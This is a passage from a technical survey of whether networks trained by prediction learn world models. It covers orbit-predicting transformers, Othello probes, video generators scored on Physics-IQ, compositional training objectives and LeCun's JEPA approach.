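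One could object that the task was impossible. The force depends on the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's orbit round a much heavier star, so the network could not have inferred it from the positions. The researchers partly allowed for this by including the true force at two moments from every test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to account for. They also trained a second network on 10 million pairs of bodies with more similar masses, which can be inferred from the bodies' movements. This network did no better, and the forces it predicted implied F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

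### States that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues also used the probe on Othello and on a much simpler world, a line of up to five positions. At each step, a walker on the line moves left, moves right or stays put, and the network receives only the list of moves. The table gives the scores for a transformer and for an LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The untrained networks started the same artificial tasks with random parameters.

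| Network | Line of five: respects state | Line of five: distinguishes states | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained to predict moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained to predict moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

On the line task, the networks scored well with only two or three positions and worse as more were added. The transformer did worse than the other designs throughout. All the networks' top predictions were legal, but this is weak evidence because staying put is legal at every position. In Othello, 99.9% of the transformer's top predictions were legal, yet learning to predict moves made it no better at treating identical boards alike and worse at telling different boards apart.

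The Othello scores probably understate what the network had learned. In a separate test, Vafa and colleagues trained networks to answer natural questions about the board, such as whether it held more black or white discs. A transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that hadn't. Representations of each square can help a network count discs, but they are much less useful for learning labels assigned to whole boards at random.

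The researchers suspected that the networks treat different states as the same when those states allow the same next moves. On a line of five positions, for example, all three moves are legal at each of the three middle positions. To test this, they calculated the D-IB score separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. For the Othello transformer, the score was 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones. The score was lower for states with the same legal moves in all five network designs they tried, in both worlds. Boards with the same legal moves may also look alike in other ways, which could explain part of the gap in Othello.

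They found further evidence for merging when they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. Even when the predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the true board. These errors don't necessarily conflict with the linear probes that read 99.6% of squares correctly in Othello-GPT, because getting all 64 squares right is much harder. If errors on different squares were independent, a probe with that accuracy would get the whole board right only about 77% of the time.

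As in Connect-4, such boards can allow different moves later, so an ideal predictor would keep them separate. But every prediction depends on the legal next moves, while a disc that doesn't affect play until ten moves later matters much less often. A network may keep information about that disc but give it little weight when learning a new task.

### Coordinates as unrelated tokens

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to its tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. A transformer starts with a random list of numbers for each token, and nothing in those lists indicates that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. The network has to learn the order of the bins from the orbits.

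Liu and colleagues examined these rows in the network that Vafa's team had released. A linear probe could recover the coordinates only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86. When they plotted a circular orbit using the probe's coordinates, the points formed four fuzzy clumps instead of a circle. They called the poor map a "deal breaker", because nobody can calculate gravity without knowing distances. That seems too strong. The network predicted positions almost perfectly, so its later layers must have worked out locations well enough to do so, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it might store the map in a form a linear probe can't read.

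They then studied whether more data would improve the map. For this they used points along sine waves, which need only one coordinate. In small transformers, the error of the map followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Giving each token a longer row of numbers helped only up to a length of about eight.

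The formula stopped working at larger sizes. With 7,000 bins, the map improved ever more slowly as the data grew to 100 million tokens, while cutting the number of bins to 128 improved it dramatically. If the formula held at 20 billion tokens, the map would be almost perfect, far better than the one in Vafa and colleagues' network. Orbits differ from sine waves, so the comparison is rough, but small training runs can clearly give very wrong forecasts of what a network represents, even if they predict its loss well.

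The simplest solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well than tokens. Liu and colleagues found that this was because each small error in a generated orbit becomes part of the input for the next step, and the errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Tokens limit this growth because every prediction has to land in one of the bins. To limit it without tokens, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the earlier positions during training, so the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than tokens for every amount of data they tried.

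### Why context length decides between Kepler and Newton

The improved network still didn't represent gravity well. When it could use the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9 and the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, which suggests it had learned something like Kepler's theory. When Liu and colleagues limited the network to the last two positions, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with only about 0.9. Context lengths in between gave intermediate results.

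Newton's laws of motion explain the difference. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) · Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed. The last term bends the path towards the star, and a(t) is the acceleration due to gravity. A network given only two positions can work out the straight line from them, but it has to compute the acceleration to predict the bend. A network given 100 positions can instead estimate the ellipse from the whole path and continue the curve, because the ellipse doesn't change during the orbit.

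The network with the long context also made more accurate predictions, because errors in individual positions matter less when it can use many positions. This result counts against the idea that a lower loss brings a network closer to the underlying law. Training for accuracy favoured Kepler's description of the orbits, and the network learned Newton's forces only when the researchers shortened its context, which made its predictions less accurate.

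The evidence that the short-context network learned Newtonian mechanics is also limited. Liu and colleagues used the same star in every simulation, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest. The same two positions therefore lead to different next ones around different stars, and a network would need at least three positions to estimate the star's mass. Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from linear probes, so it doesn't show that the network would use the force to learn a new task.

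### What the orbits could teach

Training a network on either set of orbits did little to favour Newton's theory. Kepler's ellipses exactly describe a planet's path round a heavy star when no other planets pull on it. Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time, rather than by adding up forces step by step. Half their data also had gaps of six months, in which a planet close to a star like the sun can complete three orbits. Calculating one force at the start of such a gap would predict the planet's position at the end poorly.

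The choice of variables also affects the result. A planet's position and velocity, together with the mass of its star, determine its ellipse. If the star's mass is known, the ellipse and the planet's place on it also determine the velocity. A network could therefore have all the information in Newton's description but arrange it as Kepler did. Simple functions of Newton's variables would then be complicated functions of the network's own, and it would do badly on the orbit version of the probe. This doesn't fully explain the nonsensical forces, because the network could have learned from its examples how force depends on distance. But the experiment is better evidence that the network lacked Newton's way of describing the system than that it had no coherent description.

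As with the taxi rides, the network learned what helped it predict its training data. More orbits of the same kind probably wouldn't change that, since its predictions were already almost perfect after 20 billion tokens. Scaling might help more with data from systems where Kepler's rules fail, such as those with large planets that pull one another off course. Even then, the encoding and the context length could matter more than the amount of data. Vafa and colleagues point to earlier work in which a different kind of network recovered the law of gravitation from orbits, after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

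### From orbits to internet text

Unlike these networks, a language model has Newton's law in its training data, along with thousands of worked problems that use it, so it has to recognise when the law applies rather than discover it. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this on three models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three are reasoning models, so their training went beyond prediction.

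For each of five solar systems, the researchers gave the models 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the rest. The instructions mentioned a planet orbiting the sun but referred to the forces only as "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor. According to the July 2025 version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the forces predicted by o3 and Gemini implied F ∝ m₁, and those predicted by Claude implied F ∝ 1/(m₂ − 0.50). Neither formula includes the distance between the planet and the sun.

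In the example that the paper prints, multiplying either of the two visible outcomes by the square of the planet's distance from the sun gives about 0.0212. A model could therefore have checked for an inverse-square law in one line and used it to fill in the other values correctly. The exact formulas mean little, because five systems provide only five pairs of masses to compare. But the models apparently failed to apply a law they could certainly have stated.

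In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, the computer scientist Pavel Panchekha describes giving ChatGPT Pro a harder task. He simulated 30 years of observations of a sun and a Mars-like planet, as seen from an Earth-like one. He removed the labels and told the model that the data came from a "nanocircuit" experiment with a very simple, almost geometrical explanation. After 67 minutes, the model had considered one planet circling the sun while the sun circled the observer, but it hadn't found the ellipses. When he told it that the answer involved two ellipses, it checked the claim and largely agreed. This was a single attempt with a misleading description, and Panchekha thinks he may have made the task too hard by hiding that the measurements were angles on a sphere. Newer models may well do better at both tasks.

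A small network trained only on orbits is therefore a poor guide to what a language model has learned about physics. It is a better guide to the specialised models that researchers are training on proteins, genes and molecules. Peter Chang, one of Vafa's co-authors, told MIT that people build such models hoping they will pick up knowledge of the field that is useful for other tasks. These models often have to learn from measurements in areas where nobody has yet written down the underlying law, and accurate predictions of more measurements would not show that they had learned that law.

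## Video models and the laws of motion

The orbit networks received only coordinates. Video shows far more of the physical world, such as how water spreads and where a ball comes out after rolling behind a sofa. The survey *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that people learn about the world mainly by sight, and calls video generation a direct pathway to a world model.

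OpenAI presented its video generator Sora in February 2024. *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) called scaling such models "a promising path towards building general purpose simulators of the physical world". In its sample clips, objects stayed in place as the camera moved around them, people who left the frame often came back unchanged, and a painter's strokes stayed on the canvas. OpenAI had not built in any of these behaviors and credited them to scale alone. But it chose the clips and published no measurements. It also admitted that Sora got shattering glass wrong and that food didn't always change correctly when somebody ate it.

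### From noise to a moving picture

Sora is a diffusion transformer, a transformer that generates clips by removing noise. A separate network compresses each clip into a much smaller grid of numbers, and a program cuts this grid into blocks that each cover a small area for a short time. The transformer removes noise from these blocks, which serve as its tokens, and a decoder then turns them back into pixels.

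A physics simulator calculates each moment from the one before, whereas a diffusion transformer usually works on all the frames of a clip together, so the end can influence the beginning. This let OpenAI extend a clip backwards in time, and it showed three videos that began differently and led to the same ending.

### Balls inside and outside the training range

OpenAI had not published Sora's training data, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had produced a convincing clip by learning a physical law or by imitating similar footage. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained smaller diffusion transformers of the same general design on simulated videos, so they knew every physical law and every training example.

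In the simplest films, a ball moved sideways at a constant speed. In others, two balls collided and bounced apart, or a ball flew off sideways and fell. The model received the first three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the remaining 29. A program then measured the balls' speeds and compared them with the simulator's.

The models were almost perfect within the range of sizes and speeds used in training. For the single ball, a model with 310 million parameters trained on 3 million films had an average speed error of 0.012 in the simulator's units, close to the 0.010 error the measuring program made on the true films. For balls outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427, although such a ball only had to keep moving as before.

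Training on more films did little to improve predictions at speeds outside the training range. A model with about 90 million parameters had an error of 0.433 after training on 30,000 films, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. Kang and colleagues concluded that scaling alone is not enough for a video model to discover physical laws. However, the extra films covered the same range of speeds as the first 30,000. The experiment therefore shows that more of the same data doesn't teach a network the law of inertia, but not what a wider range of data would do.

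### Copying the nearest example

When Kang and colleagues trained a model only on very slow and very fast balls and then showed it one at a medium speed, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down until it resembled one of the two groups. When they narrowed the gap between the groups, the model got most of the missing speeds right. Similarly, in collisions, the model handled unseen pairs of speeds if the training data surrounded them, but made large errors on pairs outside the range of that data.

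In another experiment, the researchers trained one model on videos of fast balls moving to the right, and a second on the same videos plus their mirror images. They then tested both on slow balls moving to the right. The first model made the balls move too fast. The second sometimes made them reverse direction, presumably because it had matched the slow ball to a mirrored video.

Kang and colleagues call this *case-based* generalisation, meaning that the model imitates the closest training example instead of applying a rule. To find out which properties determine closeness, they trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 test cases, the blue balls turned into squares and the red squares into balls soon after the opening frames. They ran similar tests on other pairs of properties and found that colour mattered most, followed by size,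 velocity and then shape. They suggest this ranking is why commercial video generators often fail to preserve the shapes of objects.

The videos of red balls and blue squares are equally consistent with two rules, that objects keep their shape and that blue objects are square. The model followed the second rule even when shown a blue ball, which reveals a good deal about its inductive bias. But ordinary footage contains balls of every colour, so a model trained on it would have a higher loss if it followed that rule. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how video models behave where their training data is sparse than of what they have learned about balls.

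### New combinations of familiar objects

The results were much better when every object was familiar and only the combination was new. To test this, Kang and colleagues used a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and sticks fall and knock into one another. Each scene had a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. They kept ten combinations for testing, and people judged whether the generated videos looked physically wrong.

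A model trained on six combinations produced abnormal videos 67% of the time. The rate fell to 18% with 30 combinations and to 10% with 60. A smaller model trained on the same 60 had a rate of 24%. The number of training videos also rose, from 600,000 to 6 million, but the researchers attributed the improvement mainly to the greater variety. The models could also combine events. One trained on videos of balls colliding and, separately, of a ball bouncing off a wall correctly predicted a collision beside a wall.

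Some errors came from the videos' limited resolution. Whether a ball fits through a gap can depend on a size difference of less than a pixel, so the opening frame doesn't contain the answer. A network may need more than pictures, such as measurements, to predict these cases.

### Filming real experiments

A simulated ball is a poor test for a model trained on real footage. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 66 small experiments filmed with real objects. In one, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of falling dominoes, and in another, a kettlebell drops onto a pillow. The researchers filmed each experiment twice from three angles, producing 396 eight-second clips.

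A model receives either the first three seconds of a filmed experiment or a single frame from the end of them, usually with a description that doesn't reveal the outcome, and generates the next five seconds. A program finds the pixels where something moves in the generated and the real film, then divides the area that moves in both by the area that moves in either. A second measure also accounts for when the movement happens, a third for how much there is, and a fourth compares the pixels' colours. Because two real takes of the same experiment score only about 0.68 on the first measure, the combined score is scaled so that a second real take would get 100.

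The best of the eight models, a version of Google's VideoPoet that was given several frames, scored 29.5. Sora came last with 10.0, yet its videos looked the most real. When Motamed and colleagues showed Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of real and generated clips, it identified the generated one 87% of the time for the least convincing model and 56% of the time for Sora. Guessing would give 50%.

The researchers found no significant correlation between realism and physics across the eight models. With so few models, only a correlation of about 0.7 or more would have been significant, so this doesn't establish that the two are unrelated. But Sora's result shows that a model can produce realistic video without predicting the physics accurately. Its physics score was low partly because it kept cutting to new camera angles after the researchers had asked for a static shot, which lowers scores heavily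 on this benchmark.

Other failures are harder to excuse. When a burning match was about to go into a glass of water, Runway's Gen 3 made a candle appear from nowhere and catch fire, although every frame was sharp. Google's Lumiere turned a red pool table green as soon as it started generating, since most pool tables are green.

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the video model Wan 2.2 received a picture of a rubber duck sitting on a table. The model generated a hand that reached in and touched the duck. This was wrong as physics, because nothing should have happened, but it may have been quite a good prediction of internet video, since people seldom upload footage in which nothing happens. Video, like text, reaches the network through people, who decide what to film and where to cut, so a perfect predictor of video would have learned their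 habits too.

### Scores in 2026

Rädsch and colleagues, with two of the original Physics-IQ researchers as advisers, also checked the benchmark. Of its 198 test clips, 69 had unclear or wrong descriptions. For example, the description of a tennis ball rolling towards a duck didn't mention the ball's speed, which a single frame can't show. In 59 clips, something unrelated to the experiment moved. The team rewrote the descriptions, excluded the unrelated movements from the scoring and scored each clip separately. They then tested six models that start from a single image.

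| Model | Original test and descriptions | Corrected test and descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 (April 2026) | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

The scores stayed far below 100 after the corrections, so the faults in the test don't explain the gap. But a score of 35 doesn't mean a model gets 35% of physics right, because the benchmark counts a generated domino that falls in a plausible but different direction as an error, and it doesn't test whether energy or momentum is conserved. Still, its rankings broadly agreed with people's judgements, especially when the models differed greatly, according to the supplement published with the final version of the original paper (Motamed, 2026).

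Sora 2's results show why no single score should be given too much weight. In October 2025, soon after its release, Rädsch and colleagues ran it once on the original test, and it scored 42.8. By December its score had fallen to 13.5 with the same descriptions, a drop they don't explain. Better descriptions roughly doubled the April score, largely by stopping unwanted camera movement, so a good part of Sora 2's score depended on whether it held the camera still.

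Jianhao Yuan and others scored 62.6 on the original test, the highest score that Rädsch and colleagues knew of and about twice what most of the six models scored. Yuan's team used a second model, trained to predict compressed representations of video instead of pixels, to steer the generator towards more plausible videos. The result suggests that a generator can often produce a better continuation than the one it gives first, though it is not evidence about a pure predictor.

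### What Veo 3 can do when asked

Three of the Physics-IQ researchers also worked on the most optimistic study of video models, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025). The study tested Google's Veo 3 on tasks Veo 3 was not specifically trained for, from marking the edges of objects to solving mazes. For each task, the model was given an instruction and generated an eight-second video of the task being done. The study argues that video models are about to change machine vision the way language models changed work with text. It compares Veo 3 with Veo 2, announced about five months earlier, to show how fast video models are improving.

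This is compatible with the low Physics-IQ scores. The researchers wanted to show that some sufficiently capable video model can do such things at all, and successes on suitable tasks are enough to show that, whereas Physics-IQ averages over awkward experiments and compares the model's video of each one with a recording.

The source of the successes is less clear. A language model rewrites the user's instruction before Veo's video generator receives it, and the researchers, who treated the two as one system, say the language model probably supplied the solution for some tasks. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same difficulty about physics. An apple may fall in a generated film because the model has learned how apples move, or because the prompt said it would. *PhyWorldBench*, another benchmark, includes "Anti-Physics" prompts, which ask for things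 like an apple that rises. A model that follows them shows that it can take instructions. Physics-IQ tests more directly what a model predicts by itself, because it leaves the outcome out of the description.

### Turning left and then right

Kang's videos and the Physics-IQ clips require no decisions after they start. To be useful for planning, a model must also respond correctly to actions, including actions that nobody took in the recording.

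Interactive generators attempt this, producing video continuously while a user steers through it. Goldman describes several, including Google's Project Genie, which builds on its Genie 3 model, and a system from the Israeli company Decart that generates frames fast enough to match the user's movements. These systems are expensive to run. Odyssey, a Californian company, has said each user of its model needs a whole Nvidia H200 chip, which can cost up to $40,000.

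These systems weaken the objection that a model trained only by watching can never learn what actions do. The first Genie, in 2024, learned from recordings of video games without labels for the players' actions, and inferred a set of actions that accounted for the changes on screen. But what it could learn still depended on what the players had done. If they rarely drove into a wall, the recordings contain little evidence of what happens next, much as the shortest taxi routes contained little evidence about wrong turns.

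A simple test of such a world is to turn left and then right, and check that the original scene comes back, apart from anything that has moved in the meantime. This resembles the compression test on taxi routes, because turning away and back leads to the same state as standing still. But a generator can pass by copying earlier frames if it still has them. When Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 in August 2025, it said the model's visual memory lasted about a minute.

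Keeping a scene consistent is harder when something is happening out of sight. If a ball is rolling towards a wall when the user looks away, it should be at the wall when the user looks back, so a generator that restores the old picture has failed. The model has to keep track of a state it isn't showing. Chen and Zhu argue in their survey that models which store the world only as flat images are bad at this. They say these models lose objects that leave the view, invent what was behind the camera, and drift as each small error becomes part of the next input. The survey reports no new measurements, but the same kind of drift sent planets into the sun when Liu and colleagues generated orbits from plain coordinates.

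### Whether broader data will close the gap

*World Models*, a survey from June 2026, concludes that video models have learned regularities that are consistent with physics, such as that things usually fall, but that nothing in the models enforces physical laws. It leaves open whether training on more video will be enough. Motamed and colleagues were optimistic, reasoning that a better understanding of physics should help a model predict.

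In the blog post *Three world-model fights, one question*, Peike Li goes further and bets that scale will close the gap outside the training range. Li points out that Kang's models were small and the films two-dimensional. Li favours models that predict each state only from earlier ones, as language models do, and cites GAIA-1, a driving model from the British company Wayve that improved with scale in a similar way.

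There is little evidence so far that predicting in strict order helps a model learn the laws of motion. VideoPoet predicts this way and came first on Physics-IQ in 2025, but the version that came first was given several frames. When given only one frame, as most of its rivals were, VideoPoet scored 20.3, behind Runway's 22.8. The orbit network also predicted strictly in order, and it didn't learn Newton's law.

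The case for broader data is stronger. In Kang's experiments, the models improved when new videos showed speeds between familiar ones or added new combinations of objects. Internet video is so varied that most everyday events probably resemble something in it. A model trained on it could learn to predict events in kitchens and traffic reliably without learning a law of motion, and still be unreliable about a machine that nobody has filmed.

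Li says the bet is lost if, in 2028, a leading model of this kind that is ten times larger than today's still does about ten times worse outside its training range than inside it, and scaling isn't shrinking the difference. This will be harder to check than it was for Kang and colleagues, who knew which speeds their models were trained on, because hardly anyone can say what is outside the range of a model trained on a large part of the world's video. Li expects the answer to come first from robots, because a robot that gets the physics wrong will fail at tasks such as holding a cup.

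## Changing what the model is trained to predict

Most of the networks described so far learned to predict the next observation, such as a turn, a move or a coordinate. Their failures could come from learning by prediction in general, or just from predicting the next observation. Several groups have tried to find out which by changing what a network predicts while keeping the same kind of data.

### Left undoes right

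Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, made the cleanest comparison so far. They built artificial worlds from numbered states and actions that lead between them. In their simplest example, four states form a circle, and the actions are a left turn and a right turn. Suppose the training data includes a left turn from state 2 to state 1. Anyone who knows that a right turn undoes a left turn can infer that a right turn from state 1 leads back to state 2, even if the data never includes that turn.

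The worlds in the main experiments had 1,024 states. "Left" led from each state to a randomly assigned partner and "right" led back, so the state numbers gave no clue to where an action would lead. The researchers withheld 5% of the transitions from training. All of these followed from the rule and the other 95%, but the researchers never told the networks the rule. Other worlds had different rules:

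- *Commutative*: two actions lead to the same state in either order.
- *Composition*: one action does the work of two others in a row, as "grandparent" means a parent's parent.
- *Periodic*: repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start.
- *Copy*: two actions always do the same thing.

The training examples were short paths, usually a starting state, an action, a middle state, a second action and a final state. In *next-state* training, the network predicted each state from everything before it. In *compositional* training, it predicted the same states, but the input left out the middle state, so the network had to work out the final state from the starting state and the two actions.

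With next-state training, transformers and three older or rival designs learned the training transitions but did no better than chance on the withheld ones, except in the trivial copy world. Making the transformer 17 times larger, the world eight times larger or the training twice as long didn't help. With compositional training, the networks got an average of 96% of the withheld transitions right in the inverse, commutative and composition worlds.

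A likely reason is that next-state training always supplies the current state. A network can get a perfect training score by memorising where each action leads from each state, without connecting left with right. When the middle state is hidden, the network has to apply the second action to something it has computed itself. Even then, a transformer in the inverse world memorised first. It predicted all the training transitions correctly after about 1,200 steps but needed 16,000 to get half of the withheld ones right.

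This doesn't mean that next-token prediction on text must fail in the same way. The taxi and Othello networks received only the moves, without the intersections or boards in between, so they already had to keep track of a hidden state. That may be one reason they learned as much as they did. Ordinary text sometimes gives the state explicitly, as when a story includes the kettle's location after every move, and sometimes leaves the reader to work it out.

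### Inferences that depend on other inferences

The networks never learned a periodic rule from compositional training, even with paths of eight actions, which are long enough to go all the way round and back to the start.

They also struggled when one inference depended on another. Suppose that "forward" and "right" lead to the same state in either order. Forward leads from state 1 to 0, and right leads from 1 to 3 and from 0 to 2. Forward and then right therefore leads from 1 to 2, and right and then forward must too, so forward leads from 3 to 2. This last transition has a *proof depth* of one if the training data contains the other three, and two if the network must first infer one of them in the same way.

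A transformer trained on two-action paths got 95% of withheld transitions right at depth one, 49% at depth two, 15% at depth three and 5% at depth four. Beyond that it did no better than chance. Training on four-action paths raised accuracy at depth two to 95%, but at the greatest depths accuracy levelled off at about 20%.

The networks seem to build each inference on earlier ones. They learned inferences in order of depth, and only 3% of their correct answers came before they had got the necessary earlier inferences right. But they mostly could not keep applying the same rule to reach arbitrary depths, as a person with a pencil could.

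### Rooms and family trees

To test whether the result holds for images, Detkov and Thomson recorded a simulated agent stepping left, right, forward and backward through 3D rooms. They trained transformers to predict what the agent would see, and counted a prediction as correct if the transformer assigned the true view the highest probability among all views in the data. The withheld steps followed from the rules of movement, such as that a step back undoes a step forward.

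Networks trained to predict the next view got 50% of these right for the inverse rule and 51% for the commutative rule. Simply shifting the pixels of the current picture scored 41% and 44%. Hiding the middle view raised the networks' accuracy to 83% and 93%.

The researchers also fine-tuned language models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on facts about 512 renamed people. The training data for some models included sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The data for the others included sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", which leave out the person in the middle. Both datasets also included the single facts. All the models were trained to predict the next token, so only the wording differed.

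The first wording left the models at about 1% on withheld facts. The second raised accuracy to 73% on grandparents and 45% on pairs such as predecessor and successor. The grandparent questions were fairly easy, because the models had already read who Dana's parent's parent was and only had to learn that "grandparent" means "parent's parent". Neither wording taught the models to get from "Dana's parent is Ines" to "Ines's child is Dana". Parents in the data had 2.5 children on average, so Ines could have children other than Dana. In an artificial family tree, giving each parent a 10% chance of a second child cut accuracy from 99% to 63%.

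The prompts contained the question but not the facts it depended on, so the models had to answer from memory. A language model can usually name Ines's child if its prompt states that Dana's parent is Ines. The experiment therefore shows how poorly models connect separate facts during fine-tuning, but it is little evidence of how well they reason about facts in the prompt.

### Predicting further ahead

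Multi-token prediction is a simple change to the usual objective in which extra output layers learn to predict several upcoming tokens at once. It needs no new data and little extra computation if the number of tokens is small. DeepSeek used it for its V3 language model (Dubois, 2026, *From Tokens to States*).

Jayden Teoh and colleagues go further in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. They train the transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. Let hₜ be the activity in the transformer's final layer after token t. A small extra network receives hₜ and the true next token, and predicts hₜ₊₁. The full loss is

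L = L_token + λ₁ · L_latent + λ₂ · L_KL

L_token is the ordinary next-token loss, and L_latent measures how far the predicted hₜ₊₁ is from the real one. L_KL measures how much the token probabilities computed from the predicted hₜ₊₁ differ from those computed from the real one. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on the added terms.

Teoh and colleagues prove that if the next-token predictions and the predictions of hₜ₊₁ are both exact, hₜ must be a belief state, meaning that it contains everything in the earlier text that helps predict the rest. In the earlier example of a random letter, a dash and the same letter, an ordinary transformer can look back at the first letter when it predicts the last. The small network can't look back, and the activity it predicts at the dash has to determine the final letter, so the activity one step earlier must already contain that letter.

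The taxi results below are for networks trained on random walks through Manhattan. In the Countdown puzzle, the network has to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a given set of numbers. The multi-token and next-latent networks learned to predict up to eight steps ahead.

| Training target | Taxi: compression | Taxi: valid routes with 75% random detours | Countdown: puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
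| Next token | 0.65 | 85% | 33% |
| Several tokens | 0.64 | 95% | 57% |
| Next latent state | 0.71 | 95% | 59% |

Predicting further ahead clearly helped, but predicting internal states did only slightly better than multi-token prediction. The difference was larger at short horizons. With one extra step, predicting internal states reached 55% on Countdown, against 39% for multi-token prediction. Teoh and colleagues also report near-perfect results on a path-finding puzzle that models fail to solve with ordinary next-token training.

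The gains nearly vanished on real text. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens averaged 59.2% on eight standard language tests, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training, but it was slightly worse at predicting the next token. Larger models might benefit more, but this experiment doesn't show whether they would.

The small extra network was useful on its own. In a test where every token shuffles five objects, a two-layer transformer trained on sequences of 12 shuffles failed on sequences of 36. The small network had learned an update rule from the transformer's internal states, and by applying it one token at a time, it was right more than 95% of the time on the longer sequences.

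### LeCun's alternative to predicting pixels

Yann LeCun wants models to predict summaries of observations instead of the observations themselves. In 2022 he proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which has an *encoder* and a *predictor*. The encoder turns an observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. The predictor predicts the embedding of something the encoder hasn't received, so no part of the system has to reproduce the picture.

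*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), from LeCun's group at Meta, uses a field of grass to illustrate his reason for predicting embeddings instead of pixels. A model that predicts pixels has to account for the exact position of every blade, which nobody can predict, while a model that predicts embeddings can ignore the grass and represent the path of a ball rolling across it. A misplaced ball may affect a few hundred pixels, while rustling grass may affect nearly all of them, so a pixel loss gives the ball little weight, much as the average loss on text gives little weight to a swapped kettle.

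V-JEPA 2 learns by filling gaps. A program removes patches from a video, and the predictor has to supply their embeddings. The loss is

‖P(E(x), Δ) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the video with patches missing, y is the full video, and Δ marks the positions of the missing patches. E is the encoder, Ē is a second copy of it (explained below), and P is the predictor. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences.

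The network can reach zero loss on this objective without learning anything. If the encoder gives every video the same embedding, the predictor is always right. Researchers call this *collapse*. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two ways to prevent it. One is to compute the targets with Ē, a copy of the encoder that follows the original slowly and that the loss can't adjust directly. The other is to add a term to the loss that rewards informative embeddings.

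The slow copy isn't fully reliable. *Understanding Early Collapse in Predictive World-Model Pretraining* reports that the loss can fall quickly early in training while the embeddings are still useless, because the copy stays so close to the encoder that prediction is trivial. The loss is therefore a worse measure of progress than it is for language models.

### Impossible events and robot arms

Psychologists test babies' grasp of physics by showing them impossible events and checking whether they look surprised. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) ran a similar test on V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. Given a possible and an impossible video, the model was correct if its prediction error, the measure of surprise, was higher for the impossible one. It was correct on 98% of pairs in the IntPhys benchmark but only 62% in InfLevel,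 where guessing would give 50%. Even a version trained on a week of video scored above chance.

The 98% isn't comparable to the low Physics-IQ scores of video generators, because telling which of two videos is impossible is much easier than generating what happens next. The result does show that prediction from ordinary footage can teach a network some physical regularities without labels.

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2's encoder, which has about a billion parameters, on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. This predictor also takes the robot's action as input, so it is a world model in the control sense, meaning that it predicts the effects of actions.

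To move an object, the robot gets a picture of the goal. A search program generates many sequences of actions, the predictor estimates the embedding each would lead to, and the program picks the sequence that ends closest to the embedding of the goal. The robot carries out the first action, and the process repeats. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed unfamiliar objects this way, although none of the training data came from those laboratories. The model received no reward and was not trained on the particular task. But the planning required more than prediction, because people supplied the goals, as pictures of intermediate steps where necessary, and the search program chose the actions.

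### JEPAs in 2026

Researchers around LeCun have since simplified the method. LeWorldModel (2026) trains the encoder and predictor together, without a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Its loss has two terms, one for predicting the next embedding and one for spreading the embeddings evenly. *Equilibrium World Models* (2026) adapts the method to economics, using the encoder to compress the state of a whole population into a short code.

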